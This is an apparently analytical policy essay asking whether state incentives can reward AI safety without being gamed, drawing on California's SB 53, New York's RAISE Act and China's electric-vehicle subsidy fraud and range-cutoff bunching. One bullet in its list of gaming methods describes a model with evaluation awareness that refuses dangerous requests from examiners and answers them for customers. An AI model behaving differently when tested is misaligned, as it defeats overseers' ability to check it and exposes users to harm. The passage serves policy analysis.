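# Can State Incentives Enforce AI Safety Without Being Gamed?

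## How can a state reward AI safety, and what counts as gaming the reward?

A targeted incentive is a benefit that a state gives only to firms that meet a stated condition. Examples are a tax credit for companies that do a certain kind of research and free computing time for companies that accept certain rules. Governments have long used such incentives to get more electric cars, more medicines for rare diseases and more efficient refrigerators. Some lawyers and policy researchers now want to use them for AI safety, meaning work that lowers the chance of serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse the systems or lose control of them. They mostly have in mind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

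In any such scheme, an official must decide which firms have earned the benefit, and can judge only by what is measurable. A firm may find it cheaper to satisfy the measure than to make its AI safe. China had this problem with its electric-car subsidies, which some manufacturers collected for cars they had never built.

### Money, computing power and permission

A state can reward a firm financially through a lower tax bill, a grant or a government contract. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research and an "AI Safety Charter" built on public purchasing. Under the charter, American firms that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government datasets for safety research.

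A state can reward AI safety with computing power instead of cash. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and most universities and young companies cannot afford them. A state can lend out its own machines or pay for time on commercial ones. The British government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered each successful project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, but no cash. Through its *Cloud access call*, the government aims to give about 20 projects up to £400,000 each in commercial computing time.

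With permission, the state withholds something the firm would otherwise have. A drug company can't sell a drug until it has satisfied the medicines regulator. Similarly, an AI developer would need a licence or approval before releasing a model. A firm that fails this kind of condition loses a market, not just the bonus it would lose under the other kinds.

### How a mandate differs

A mandate binds a firm whether or not the firm wants anything from the state. One example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 and reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers any developer that trains a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a count called training compute that includes later fine-tuning. Covered developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents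 within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The attorney general can sue these large developers for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for large developers will rise to $3 million after a first violation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will receive the reports, and it had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois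 has passed a similar law that adds independent audits. Neither California nor New York requires official approval before release, so neither uses the permission lever.

### Why reward what a law could require?

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, bases the answer partly on federal politics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 framed AI policy as a race with China and called for curbs on state regulation, and the industry fights even light rules. A tax credit imposes no cost on a firm that does not want it, and no senator has to argue for restricting American companies. This is a fair account of federal politics in April 2026, when Arbel was writing, but it describes the states less well, since New York's governor had signed the final RAISE Act less than a month earlier.

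Arbel also argues that nobody yet knows what a good mandate would contain: "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." Rewards could pay for finding out. Practices adopted this way might later become the standard of "reasonable care" by which courts judge negligence, and they might change habits inside companies that regulators cannot observe. Arbel notes that the American nuclear industry set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, before regulators had written the norms down. This argument is stronger than the political one because it does not depend on who holds office. But if nobody can describe safe practice well enough to require it, nobody can describe it well enough to reward it either. Mistakes in designing rewards still do less harm, because a badly drawn credit wastes public money, while a badly drawn prohibition can keep good products off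 the market.

One objection to rewards is that a firm can decline them. The British call would give any applicant at most 1.4 million GPU hours, which a company with 25,000 GPUs of its own gets through in 56 hours. Such a company seems unlikely to change its release plans to win them. The firms that sign up will tend to be those that already meet the condition or nearly do, so the state rewards safety it would have had anyway, and the careless firms stay out.

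Arbel accepts that rewards alone may not bring every firm up to a high standard, but argues that they can still influence rich firms. The aim is to affect where a firm assigns its next team of engineers or cluster of chips. By Arbel's account, OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A credit might well change a decision like that. It would have much less effect on a firm that expects to lose its lead if it delays by a month. Rich firms could not ignore a reward that consisted of permission to release a model, but only because a firm that needs a licence to release has no real option to decline, which makes the reward a mandate.

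### What exists in late 2026

No public computing programme described below, except possibly China's, appears to require developers to pass a safety test of their models before they get chips, and the tax credits are still proposals. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025) put that question to forecasters and noted that no bill tying tax relief to a security audit of AI models had got past the proposal stage. Seven months later, Arbel was still writing about safety credits as something to be created.

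Britain has the most varied set of offers. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a state programme for AI startups with up to 1 million GPU hours per company and up to £100 million in government contracts. The programme judges applicants for computing time on strategic relevance, plans for growth, technical quality and need. It also carries out due diligence and expects firms to obey the law. One of its first four purchasing challenges asks for ways to manage the risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Buying a safety product in this way is different from preferring suppliers whose own models are safe. The open access call comes a little closer to that preference, since one of its four scoring criteria covers "ethical or responsible research", but applicants meet that criterion by writing a good answer.

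A state can't enforce a condition that AI be "trustworthy" until somebody defines a test for it. The European Union has written the term into law. In 2024 the European Parliament wanted to reserve EU supercomputers for proposals to develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI. The final regulation created an "AI factory pillar for trustworthy and ethical AI" (Council of the EU, 2024). It left the special access conditions to a governing board, which has to consider the needs of startups and researchers (European Parliament, *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The general commitments listed by EuroHPC JU, which runs the machines, are to acknowledge the free computing time in publications, help publicise the work and send in a final report (*FAQs AI Factories*). Individual calls can add more.

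Much larger sums are planned for the "gigafactories", data centres built for very large models. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets aside €100 million or €200 million of EU money for the first phase of each project, and participating states must at least match it. The builders must comply with the EU's AI Act, which already binds them. They must also screen users across the whole facility, but the stated worry is foreign access that could harm the Union's security or autonomy. Public bodies will also buy safety services, including guardrails for AI models and tools for auditing them.

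The best overview for the United States, India and China is *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute that tabulates who gets access to public computing and on what terms. The American pilot programme chose users on research merit. India barred users from reselling the computing they received. Chinese cities gave out vouchers worth 40% to 50% of computing costs, mostly with conditions on where a firm was located, though the table also lists registration requirements for large language models. Registration is a form of permission, and it is the closest thing in the table to a condition on the model itself. Davies and Vipra do name "development practices and safety requirements" among the conditions used, but their interviewees said the most common were open publication and particular licences. The survey is two years old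 and does not cover general purchasing rules, so it cannot rule out a safety clause in a government contract in any of the three countries.

California may be the next place to decide whether to make safety a condition of state support. SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and a consortium is due to recommend by 1 January 2027 who should be allowed to use it. The statute asks for a cluster that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, and the consortium could recommend making safety a condition of access or leave it as a stated aim. The CHIPS and Science Act, the US chip-subsidy law, is a recent example of the second outcome. Many of its conditions were not legally binding and fell away as officials put the law into practice, according to the AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*.

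### Why every condition rests on a proxy

California's SB 53 aims to keep the probability of catastrophe low. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure the probability of such an incident by examining a model, and a year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, because a careless developer would usually have such a year too. The rule therefore has to reward a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real goal. China's car subsidies used driving range as a proxy for clean transport. For AI, possible proxies include training compute, spending on safety research, published documents, test scores and an auditor's certificate.

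Each of these measures can change without any change in the danger. Training compute measures the size of the effort that went into a model, and the California legislature found that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. It ordered a yearly review of the thresholds, which must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify them. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a developer can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. Arbel reports research showing that scores on safety benchmarks correlate heavily with general capability, so a state that paid for higher scores could end up paying companies to build more powerful models, which they were already doing.

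### Five ways to game a condition

Compliance gaming means meeting the letter of a condition, or appearing to, without delivering what the condition was for. It includes fraud, and it includes target-chasing that breaks no law. With AI it could take these forms:

- Fabrication, which is gaming by false records: a developer claims a reward for safety tests that nobody ran.
- Designing to a notch, a threshold at which the reward jumps: a developer stops training just short of 10^26 operations and escapes SB 53.
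- Relabelling, which is moving existing spending under a rewarded heading: a company books its ordinary bug-fixing as safety research.
- Behaving well only under test: a model that can recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, refuses dangerous requests from examiners and answers them for customers.
- A checker with reason to look away: an auditor passes a developer because the developer chooses and pays its auditors.

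Laws against lying deal mainly with fabrication. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that stays under the compute threshold has not lied. Notches also appear wherever officials want simple rules. The gigafactory tender offers €100 million in EU money to a project that starts with at least 25,000 chips of a standard performance and €200 million to one that starts with at least 40,000, capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Chips beyond each minimum add no funding, so a consortium that planned on 38,000 has a strong reason to add another 2,000.

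Careful design can sometimes resolve conflicts of interest among checkers. Applicants to the British open access call have to review one another's proposals. To keep them from gaining by marking down rivals, the organisers assign the proposals so that nobody's scores affect the ranking of their own bid.

Whether a firm games a reward depends on how its expected payoff from cheating compares with its payoffs from complying and declining. Let B be the value of the benefit, c the cost of meeting the condition, g the cost of faking it, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss to a firm that gets caught. A firm that declines gets nothing, an honest firm gets B − c, and a cheat can expect B − g − pL. Honesty is the best choice only when c is no more than B and no more than g + pL. Suppose a credit is worth $10 million, the real work costs $8 million, the paperwork for a false claim costs $1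 million, and one cheat in ten gets caught and loses $10 million. The honest firm clears $2 million and the cheat expects $8 million. To make honesty as profitable as cheating, the state would have to catch seven cheats in ten or raise the loss to $70 million. With L fixed, a larger credit would attract more firms but would not reduce the advantage of cheating, because B appears in both payoffs.

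Arbel is less worried about gaming. Arbel argues that companies already have every incentive to spend on capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the damage to a firm's reputation. That may be true of elaborate schemes, but relabelling spending takes little more than a change to a budget heading. Arbel concedes that firms can in principle game tax credits, and has more faith in prestige, such as a presidential medal or a public safety leaderboard, arguing that a lab cannot consistently fake the technical achievement behind it. But if safety scores mostly follow capability, a leaderboard may reward the top lab for its capability rather than its safety, even if the lab has faked nothing.

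## How were China's electric-car subsidies defrauded, and what did the state do about it?

China subsidised electric vehicles from 2009 to 2022. The scheme covered battery-powered, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell cars, buses and trucks. By the end of 2015 the central government had spent 33.4 billion yuan on it, about $5 billion at the time. Production had grown from a couple of thousand vehicles a year to about 330,000, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation's briefing *Adjustment to Subsidies for New Energy Vehicles in China* (2017). Some of the vehicles counted in those figures did not exist, and thousands of real ones stood idle.

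### How the money reached the carmaker

Officially, the subsidy belonged to the buyer, but the manufacturer claimed it. Under the local rules of the city of Chongqing's finance bureau, 重庆市财政局 (2016), the buyer paid the price less the subsidy, and the central government then reimbursed the manufacturer for the difference. The manufacturer therefore both reported each sale and received the government's payment for it.

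Officials typically verified the reports by counting the vehicle licences that local authorities had issued. Some manufacturers bribed the local registration office to issue licences for vehicles they had never produced. According to the ICCT, relying on licences was less of a problem for private cars, because the owners registered them directly. Buses and other fleet vehicles lacked this independent check.

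The state also paid part of the money before it had settled a year's claims. When a claim turned out to be false, officials often had to recover money from the firm, which is harder than refusing to pay it.

A false document for a bus brought in far more money than one for a car. Under the official schedule for 2016, gov.cn's *2016年新能源汽车推广应用补助标准* (2015), a battery-powered car earned between 25,000 and 55,000 yuan, depending on its range, while a battery-powered bus of 10 to 12 metres could earn 500,000. Local governments commonly added their own subsidies. Wang (2017) reported in *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b* that the national audit office inspected 6,801 vehicles from 13 companies and found 3,511 electric buses with subsidies above 70% of the sale price.

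It was also easy to become a manufacturer. The entry rules dated from 2009, when officials wanted to get the industry started, and let small vehicle-conversion firms build complete electric vehicles, according to the Chinese business newspaper 中国产经新闻's article *“骗补”引发行业震荡 新能源汽车“淘汰赛”开启*.

### Forged papers, unfinished buses and small batteries

Gemsea Coach, a bus maker in Suzhou, near Shanghai, collected 261.6 million yuan in subsidies for 1,131 electric vehicles, or about 231,000 yuan each. AP's *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal* reports that it had made no electric buses. The finance ministry found that Gemsea had invented virtually its whole electric-vehicle business. Reuters' *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations* (2016) reports that the company had forged manufacturing certificates, sales certificates and vehicle licences. These forged papers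 could have matched one another perfectly, so exposing the fraud required checking whether the buses existed.

Higer, another Suzhou bus maker, claimed subsidies too early for 1,683 buses, which had vehicle licences but were still unfinished at the end of 2015. (Its legal name is King Long United Automotive Industry, and some reports list it as King Long.) Higer received 519 million yuan in advance payments for them, about 308,000 yuan per bus. The head of a Beijing car-repair company told 中国产经新闻 that the trick was to have "plates but no vehicle", with the plates obtained through irregular channels.

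The ministry also found that three other bus makers, Chery Wanda, Wuzhoulong and Shaolin, had claimed subsidies for vehicles they had not finished building. AP described all five companies as collecting money for buses "they never made." That description fits Gemsea much better than the rest, because Gemsea claimed for vehicles that did not exist. The other four lied about how far along their vehicles were, and may well have finished them later.

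Lifan and Hengtong, both based in Chongqing, sold vehicles whose batteries had less capacity than advertised. Reuters' *Why China is Punishing These Electric Carmakers* (2016) reports 2,395 such vehicles at Lifan, with subsidies of 114 million yuan, and 1,176 at Hengtong between 2013 and 2015. The battery is usually the most expensive part of an electric vehicle, so a smaller one saves the maker money. Counting licences could not reveal the shortfall, because the vehicles and their licences were real.

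Idle vehicles are harder to classify as fraud, because the vehicles existed and the rules of the time paid for sales, not driving. Investigators found that some companies had left vehicles unused once the subsidy arrived. The audit office examined 35,500 electric vehicles bought by 16 companies and found that 2,200 had stood unused for at least a year. Another 17,200, nearly half, covered less than 3,000 kilometres a year. Some sales were barely genuine because the buyer was affiliated with the seller, though on an invoice they looked much like any other sale. Officials cut some of BYD's claims for 2015 because affiliated firms had left the vehicles idle.

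### Why so many claims came in late 2015

In April 2015 the government published a schedule for a new phase of subsidy cuts, starting in 2016. It was also raising the technical requirements for subsidised vehicles from that year, and local governments were bringing in new rules of their own. Manufacturers hurried to build and sell on the old terms. Sales surged in the second half of 2015 and more than quadrupled over the full year, to 331,000.

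The end of the year thus worked as a notch, set by date instead of by size or driving range. Most of the rush was probably lawful, since working overtime to beat a deadline breaks no rule. But a bus maker with hundreds of half-built vehicles in December stood to lose some or all of the subsidy on each, unless it got them licensed a few weeks before they were ready. This was a smaller lie than Gemsea's, and perhaps easier for managers to justify to themselves, but it cost the state twice as much at Higer alone. A tax credit for AI safety that shrank on an announced date would similarly tempt developers to report tests as complete while still running them.

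### The investigation and the penalties

The finance ministry investigated for about eight months in 2016 and examined 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles. The government paid no subsidies to electric-vehicle makers in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe* (2016). On 8 September the ministry named Gemsea, Higer, Chery Wanda, Wuzhoulong and Shaolin as "classic cases". All five had to pay back the money. The ministry revoked Gemsea's production licence and fined the other four an extra 50% of what they had wrongly received. (AP has Gemsea paying the fine as well.)

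Higer had to pay about 778 million yuan, which included the 519 million and a fine of 259 million. From 2016 it also lost its right to central subsidies, which it could regain only after officials approved its reforms. Lifan and Hengtong, whose cases became public in October, were punished less severely. They lost the right to advance payment for 2016, according to 财富中文网's *中国处罚电动汽车制造商,新能源汽车发展或受影响* (2016), and Hengtong was also fined about 62 million yuan.

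Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Face Sanctions For False Claims* (2016) puts the total for the five companies at 489.4 million yuan, while Reuters and AP put it at about 1 billion. Caixin's figure cannot cover all five, because Higer alone received 519 million. It almost certainly excludes Higer, since adding Higer's money gives 1.008 billion, which fits the Reuters and AP reports. The right total is therefore 1.01 billion yuan.

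"Everyone knows it can't be just these five companies," the analyst Zhou Jincheng said in Bloomberg's *China Verifying More EV Funding Wrongdoing, Automaker Group Says*. Zhou thought officials were afraid that investigating too widely would stifle the industry. An official of the state-backed carmakers' association said in the same report that there was other wrongdoing besides funding fraud, but would not discuss the other companies involved. By October the government had accused more than 25 carmakers, including Nissan and Hyundai, of breaking the subsidy rules.

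At the annual session of China's parliament in March 2017, the finance minister, Xiao Jie, announced that the state had recovered 2.3 billion yuan. The investigation had uncovered an estimated 10 billion yuan of fraud, according to Pan's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud*. On these figures, the state had recovered 23% of the money six months after the first penalties. The 10 billion estimate is uncertain because Pan does not explain who made it or whether it includes idle vehicles and undersized batteries. The audit office later reported 1.67 billion yuan of subsidies obtained by cheating, apparently from a narrower sample.

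The 2.3 billion yuan figure is more reliable, and more than half of it must have come from firms other than the five that the ministry singled out in September. Even if those five had repaid in full by then, they would account for only 1.01 billion, leaving at least 1.29 billion from other firms.

### The rules from 2017

Four central agencies issued new rules on 29 December 2016 that took effect on 1 January 2017. The rules cut the subsidies, required better proof and introduced harsher penalties.

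The central subsidy for battery-powered cars and plug-in hybrids fell by about 20% for 2017 and 2018, with another 20% cut to follow for 2019 and 2020. Buses lost more. The maximum subsidy for a 12-metre battery-powered bus dropped from 500,000 yuan to 300,000, or to 200,000 for a fast-charging model. According to IEA's *Subsidy scheme and product technology requirement for promotion of new energy vehicles*, local subsidies could no longer exceed half of the central subsidy for the same vehicle. This cap also limited how generous a city could be to its own carmakers.

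A smaller subsidy makes fraud less tempting for a firm like Gemsea, which was not going to build any electric buses and so could only cheat or do nothing. But it does little to make honesty more profitable than cheating, because both earn the same subsidy. Officials therefore also had to make faking more expensive or riskier.

Under the new standard of proof, the industry ministry would work with local authorities to collect invoices and registration papers before it released any money, and local authorities or outside inspectors would carry out regular or random checks. To qualify, vehicles not owned by private individuals had to have driven at least 30,000 kilometres, according to the odometer and other data. Every new electric vehicle, including private ones, had to carry a monitoring system that reported on it in real time.

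The 30,000-kilometre figure had a precedent in a separate subsidy that the transport ministry (交通运输部) paid towards the running of electric city buses. From the 2015 intake onwards, a bus had to cover 30,000 kilometres a year to earn it. Buses that ran for only part of a year had to average 2,500 kilometres a month. An ordinary city bus could presumably cover that distance in regular service.

The mileage requirement was a serious obstacle to fraud. To collect on its 1,131 vehicles, Gemsea would have had to drive them about 34 million kilometres in total, or 1,000 hours each at an average of 30 kilometres an hour. A cheat could wind an odometer forward in minutes, but would also have had to send the authorities months of false monitoring data that matched it. Higer might still have gained by backdating a licence to get an earlier year's rate, but it would have had to finish and deliver the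 bus before being paid.

The mileage rule was also the first serious measure against idle vehicles. Nearly half the vehicles in the audit office's sample were driven less than 3,000 kilometres a year, and at that rate a bus would have taken more than ten years to qualify. Mileage was still a proxy, because an operator could have driven empty buses in circles, but the operator would have had to pay for wages and electricity for every kilometre. The rule did not address undersized batteries, which inspectors had to find by comparing the battery in the vehicle with the one in the application.

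The state also increased the penalties. Firms that cheated now risked suspension of production, confiscation of illegal income and removal from the official catalogue, where they had to be listed to build vehicles legally. The authorities could also bring charges against senior managers. It is doubtful that the earlier penalty, repayment with a 50% fine, was enough to deter anyone, and the new penalties were a much larger threat because they put a firm's whole business at risk.

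The state had in effect turned the subsidy for fleet vehicles into a holdback, a payment it withheld until it had verified performance. The manufacturer gave the buyer a discount immediately, then waited for the subsidy until the buyer had driven far enough. A busy taxi could reach the required distance in a few months, while a lightly used van might take years, and the manufacturer had no control over how much either was driven.

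Advance payment either survived in some form or came back. In a budget notice for 2024, 重庆市财政局 (2023) allotted 896 million yuan, partly to settle claims for 2021 and earlier years and partly as advance payment for 2021 and 2022. Firms had to return any overpayment found in the settlement, and the bureau gave two manufacturers, Qingling and SAIC Hongyan, until 20 January 2024 to do so. This clawback was much more routine than the one in 2016, which involved a scandal, but the state was again trying to recover money it had already paid out.

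### What happened to sales

In January 2017, the first month of the new rules, electric-vehicle sales fell 74% from a year earlier, to 5,682, and production fell 69%, to 6,889. Pan attributes the drop to confusion over the rules, because the government had not yet said which models would qualify. Buyers who expected lower subsidies also had good reason to buy in December, so one month's sales probably exaggerate the damage. Annual sales rose from 507,000 in 2016 to nearly 1.4 million in 2020, according to Huang in *A Single Carmaker Took a Third of China’s USD203 Million*.

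Honest manufacturers had already suffered in 2016, because the state stopped paying everyone while it looked for the cheats. Bloomberg named Anhui Jianghuai as a company that would have made a loss without the subsidies. Late in the year, a vice-president of the truck and bus maker Foton complained that officials had still not published the next list of eligible models and that sales had suffered badly. Sales in 2016 fell more than a quarter short of the government's target of 700,000. Analysts had warned that the investigation would make the target harder to reach, but it may have been too high anyway, because part of the demand in 2015 had been fictitious.

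### The settlement of 2025

In June 2025 the industry ministry published a preliminary audit of subsidy claims for vehicles sold between 2016 and 2020. Manufacturers had claimed about 2.93 billion yuan for 75,814 vehicles. Officials accepted 54,089 and rejected 21,725, or 28.7%, which reduced the payment by 864.9 million yuan. The main reasons for rejection were unsuitable documents, missing operating data and too few kilometres driven (熊 and 龚, 2025, *国内车企新能源补贴清算现8.6亿元差额*, China Securities Journal).

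Early news coverage made this look like a new scandal. Reuters reported that two of China's biggest carmakers, Chery and BYD, had "improperly claimed" a combined $53 million. The two companies accounted for 58% of the rejected vehicles and about 44% of the rejected money. Chery said it had hidden nothing. In a follow-up two days after Chery's statement, Reuters noted that the government had not alleged fraud (*Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars*, 2025).

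Of the 7,663 Chery vehicles that officials rejected, 7,643 lacked the right certificates and only 19 had driven too little. Chery said the audit had asked for receipts from the final point of sale, which the rules had not required dealers to collect when the vehicles were sold. More than five years later, the company said, it could no longer find the receipts. When it asked the authorities what to do, they advised it to submit every vehicle and let the reviewers decide, and it gave the authorities a list of the vehicles without receipts. Chery added that the state had not prepaid the subsidies claimed in this round, so the company had nothing to give back.

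The pattern of rejections supports Chery's account. For 2019, its main company submitted 4,793 vehicles and won approval for 21, and its electric-car subsidiary submitted 2,443 and won approval for 4. So many rejections, almost all for the same reason, look more like a failure to collect receipts than thousands of separate lies. This does not prove that all the cars reached real customers, because without the receipts officials had no good way to tell genuine sales from false ones.

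BYD's vehicles were rejected for more varied reasons. Officials turned down 396 in 2017 and 525 in 2018 because the company had not uploaded their operating data. In 2019 they rejected 512 of the 603 vehicles BYD submitted of one model because they had not been driven far enough, and in 2020 they rejected 168 because the batteries did not match the declared specifications. The 2017 rules had introduced or tightened checks of this kind, and reviewers were now refusing vehicles for how they had been used on the road as well as for their paperwork. BYD gave no public explanation.

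### Why 28.7% does not describe the programme

Most of the vehicles sold between 2016 and 2020 had gone through earlier settlements, and the 2025 audit covered the rest. According to Chery's statement in uSMART's *奇瑞汽車:補貼尚未發放 申報無欺瞞或違規*, the round pooled vehicles from those years whose claims were still incomplete. A claim still open after five or more years is much more likely than the average claim to have a problem, such as a lost receipt or a vehicle that has hardly been driven.

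The earlier rounds were far larger. Officials rejected 322 of the 57,816 vehicles, or 0.6%, in the second list of claims for 2016, according to Daisy in *Yutong, Zhongtong, Ankai take up half of RMB 16.8 billion*. Li reports in *NEV companies received USD 5 billion in subsidies from the Chinese government* that a settlement the industry ministry published in September 2021 covered more than a million vehicles.

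| Settlement | Vehicles claimed | Vehicles accepted | Amount approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second list for 2016 | 57,816 | 57,494 | 16.8 billion yuan | Daisy |
| 2016–2020, published 2021 | not given | over 1 million | 32.9 billion yuan | Li |
| 2016–2020, preliminary, June 2025 | 75,814 | 54,089 | 2.07 billion yuan | 熊 and 龚 |

The 21,725 rejected vehicles are less than 2% of all the vehicles in the table. This is not the programme's overall rejection rate, because Li does not report how many vehicles officials turned down in 2021. Chery raised the rejection rate in the 2025 round, which would have been 21% without its vehicles.

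Journalists have repeatedly mistaken one round of payments for the whole programme. Caixin's *China’s Total NEV Subsidies Jumped Tenfold* (2021) compared 864 million yuan for 2016 with 10.5 billion for 2020, and concluded that annual payments had grown more than tenfold. But the 2021 settlement included only 7,278 vehicles from 2016, because the state had already dealt with most of that year's vehicles. The second list for 2016 alone was worth 16.8 billion yuan, so payments for 2016 were higher than the 10.5 billion that Caixin gives for 2020.

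Huang repeated the mistake in August 2025, after the ministry had published a further review of the leftover claims. That review approved nearly 1.7 billion yuan, down from 2.07 billion in June. Huang presents the 1.7 billion as China's total electric-vehicle subsidies for the five years and BAIC's electric-car unit as the largest recipient, with 560 million, but BYD had received nearly 4 billion in the 2021 settlement alone. The August review does show that the June figures were not final. The preliminary round had approved all 538 of Tesla's vehicles, worth about 11.2 million yuan, but Tesla then lost 7.6 million of that.

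### Gains from the reforms, and the price of delay

After 2017 the disputes shifted from fictitious and unfinished buses, as in the 2016 cases, to missing receipts, missing data and low mileage, as in the 2025 cases. This is some evidence that the new checks kept out the crudest frauds. That explanation is plausible, because it is hard to document 30,000 kilometres of driving for a bus that doesn't exist.

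The checks coincided with shrinking subsidies per vehicle, which also reduced the incentive to cheat. In the 2021 settlement, BYD's average fell from about 103,600 yuan for vehicles sold in 2016 to 17,450 for those sold in 2020, partly because the rates had dropped and probably also because buses made up less of the total. Fraud with private cars had always been harder, because an owner had to register each one in person. Nobody has separated the effect of the mileage rule from that of the smaller subsidies. Some firms may also have learned to cheat in ways that auditors have not found.

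The mileage rule is a useful precedent for AI because subsidised vehicles produced the evidence by being driven, which is what the state wanted. A developer's report on its own safety tests is more like Gemsea's manufacturing certificate, since in both cases the recipient of the money writes the evidence about itself. Records of the computing time a developer used for safety work would be closer to mileage, because faking them would require occupying real chips. However, they would show only effort, which may not make a model safer.

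China could have introduced the mileage rule before 2017, since odometers already existed and the transport ministry was already applying the same threshold to the running costs of city buses. The finance ministry relied on registration papers until it had spent more than 33 billion yuan and sales were quadrupling in a year. If the estimate of 10 billion yuan in fraud is roughly right, 7.7 billion was still missing in March 2017. Honest firms were also hurt, first when the subsidies stopped for everyone in 2016 and again when the government announced the new rules three days before they took effect.

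The slow settlements did a different kind of harm. When officials asked Chery for receipts in 2025, some of the cars were nine years old. If the rules had required a receipt at the time of sale, dealers could easily have kept one, and a missing receipt would have been a good reason for suspicion. By 2025 a missing receipt was very weak evidence of fraud, and Chery's claims shrank by about 237 million yuan, quite possibly for cars that people had bought and driven.

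## How did carmakers chase the subsidy targets without breaking the rules?

Most of the firms that collected China's electric-car subsidies sold real cars to real buyers, but they could legally earn more by designing those cars around the payment schedule. For passenger cars, the state based the subsidy on driving range, the distance a car covers on a full battery in an official test, and the payment rose in steps as range increased.

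### What one kilometre was worth

Under the 2016 subsidy schedule on gov.cn, a battery-powered car earned nothing if its range was below 100 km, 25,000 yuan from 100 km, 45,000 from 150 km and 55,000 from 250 km. Raising a car's range from 149 to 150 km therefore earned its maker another 20,000 yuan per car sold. Further increases earned nothing more until the range reached 250 km, which added 10,000 yuan.

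Some cities increased the jumps in subsidy at the range cutoffs. In 2016, Shenzhen used the central government's cutoffs and added 25,000, 45,000 or 60,000 yuan per car to the central subsidy, so reaching 150 km raised the combined subsidy by up to 40,000 yuan.

Whether it was profitable to extend a car's range to the next subsidy tier depended on the cost of the extra range. *Attribute-based Subsidies and Market Power* (Barwick, Kwon and Li, 2024) estimates that each additional kilowatt-hour (kWh) of battery added about 6.2 km. That kilowatt-hour cost the maker about 3,620 yuan in 2015, and the cost fell by roughly 20% a year. On those figures, an extra kilometre cost about 470 yuan in 2016. Leaving aside redesign costs, a firm could have extended a car's range from 110 km to 150 km for about 19,000 yuan, and the extra subsidy alone would have more than covered that. Extending a car's range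 from 151 km to 200 km would have cost about 23,000 yuan and brought in no extra subsidy.

A carmaker could also make the car lighter. Removing 10 kg from parts other than the battery added about 1 km of range and cut the cost of making the car by 1,130 yuan. But buyers like heavier cars, partly because they feel safer in them. So a firm 10 km short of a cutoff could either spend about 4,700 yuan on a bigger battery or remove about 94 kg, which would save money but make the car less appealing to buyers.

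Bus subsidies also rose in steps, based on length. A bus of exactly 6 metres earned 20% of the standard rate for its class, and one slightly longer earned 50%. At the top rate of 500,000 yuan, the first centimetre beyond 6 metres was worth 150,000 yuan. A research tax credit that starts at a spending threshold, or an export rule that starts at a given chip speed, also makes a small change at the threshold worth a lot.

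### Cars at the cutoffs

Barwick and colleagues checked whether carmakers responded to the subsidy cutoffs, using official range-test results and registrations from 2015 to 2018 in the 40 cities with the most electric-car sales. These cities accounted for 69% of the national total. They counted each model once for every year it was on sale, which gave 279 electric "model-years". In 41% of these, the car's range was at a cutoff or less than 5 km above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

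The pattern is visible in the seventh catalogue of electric models exempt from purchase tax. Of the first 13 cars listed, 11 had a range of 150 to 155 km or 250 to 255 km. The other two had ranges of 115 and 320 km.

The clusters moved in the same year as the subsidy cutoffs, which can't be explained by round numbers like 150 and 250 km looking good in advertisements. Until 2015 the minimum range was 80 km. In 2016 the state raised it to 100 km, with the big jump in payment at 150 km, and every battery-powered car in the sample had a range of at least 150 km. In 2018 the state added cutoffs at 300 and 400 km, and cars began to cluster there for the first time. The 2018 evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because few earlier cars could have reached 300 km whatever the subsidy.

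Some of this work made the cars better. Almost every model in the sample gained range from one year to the next, in some cases more than 100 km. The makers fitted much larger batteries and quite often made the rest of the car lighter. A driver could go further in a 150 km car than in a 110 km one, and the state wanted people to buy longer-range cars.

Barwick and colleagues estimate that a carmaker at a cutoff would have paid about 140 yuan per car to have the cutoff 1 km lower. The last kilometre of range cost roughly that much more to add than it brought in from buyers, so it was wasteful to add range that customers did not value enough to pay for.

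### Would a smoother subsidy have been better?

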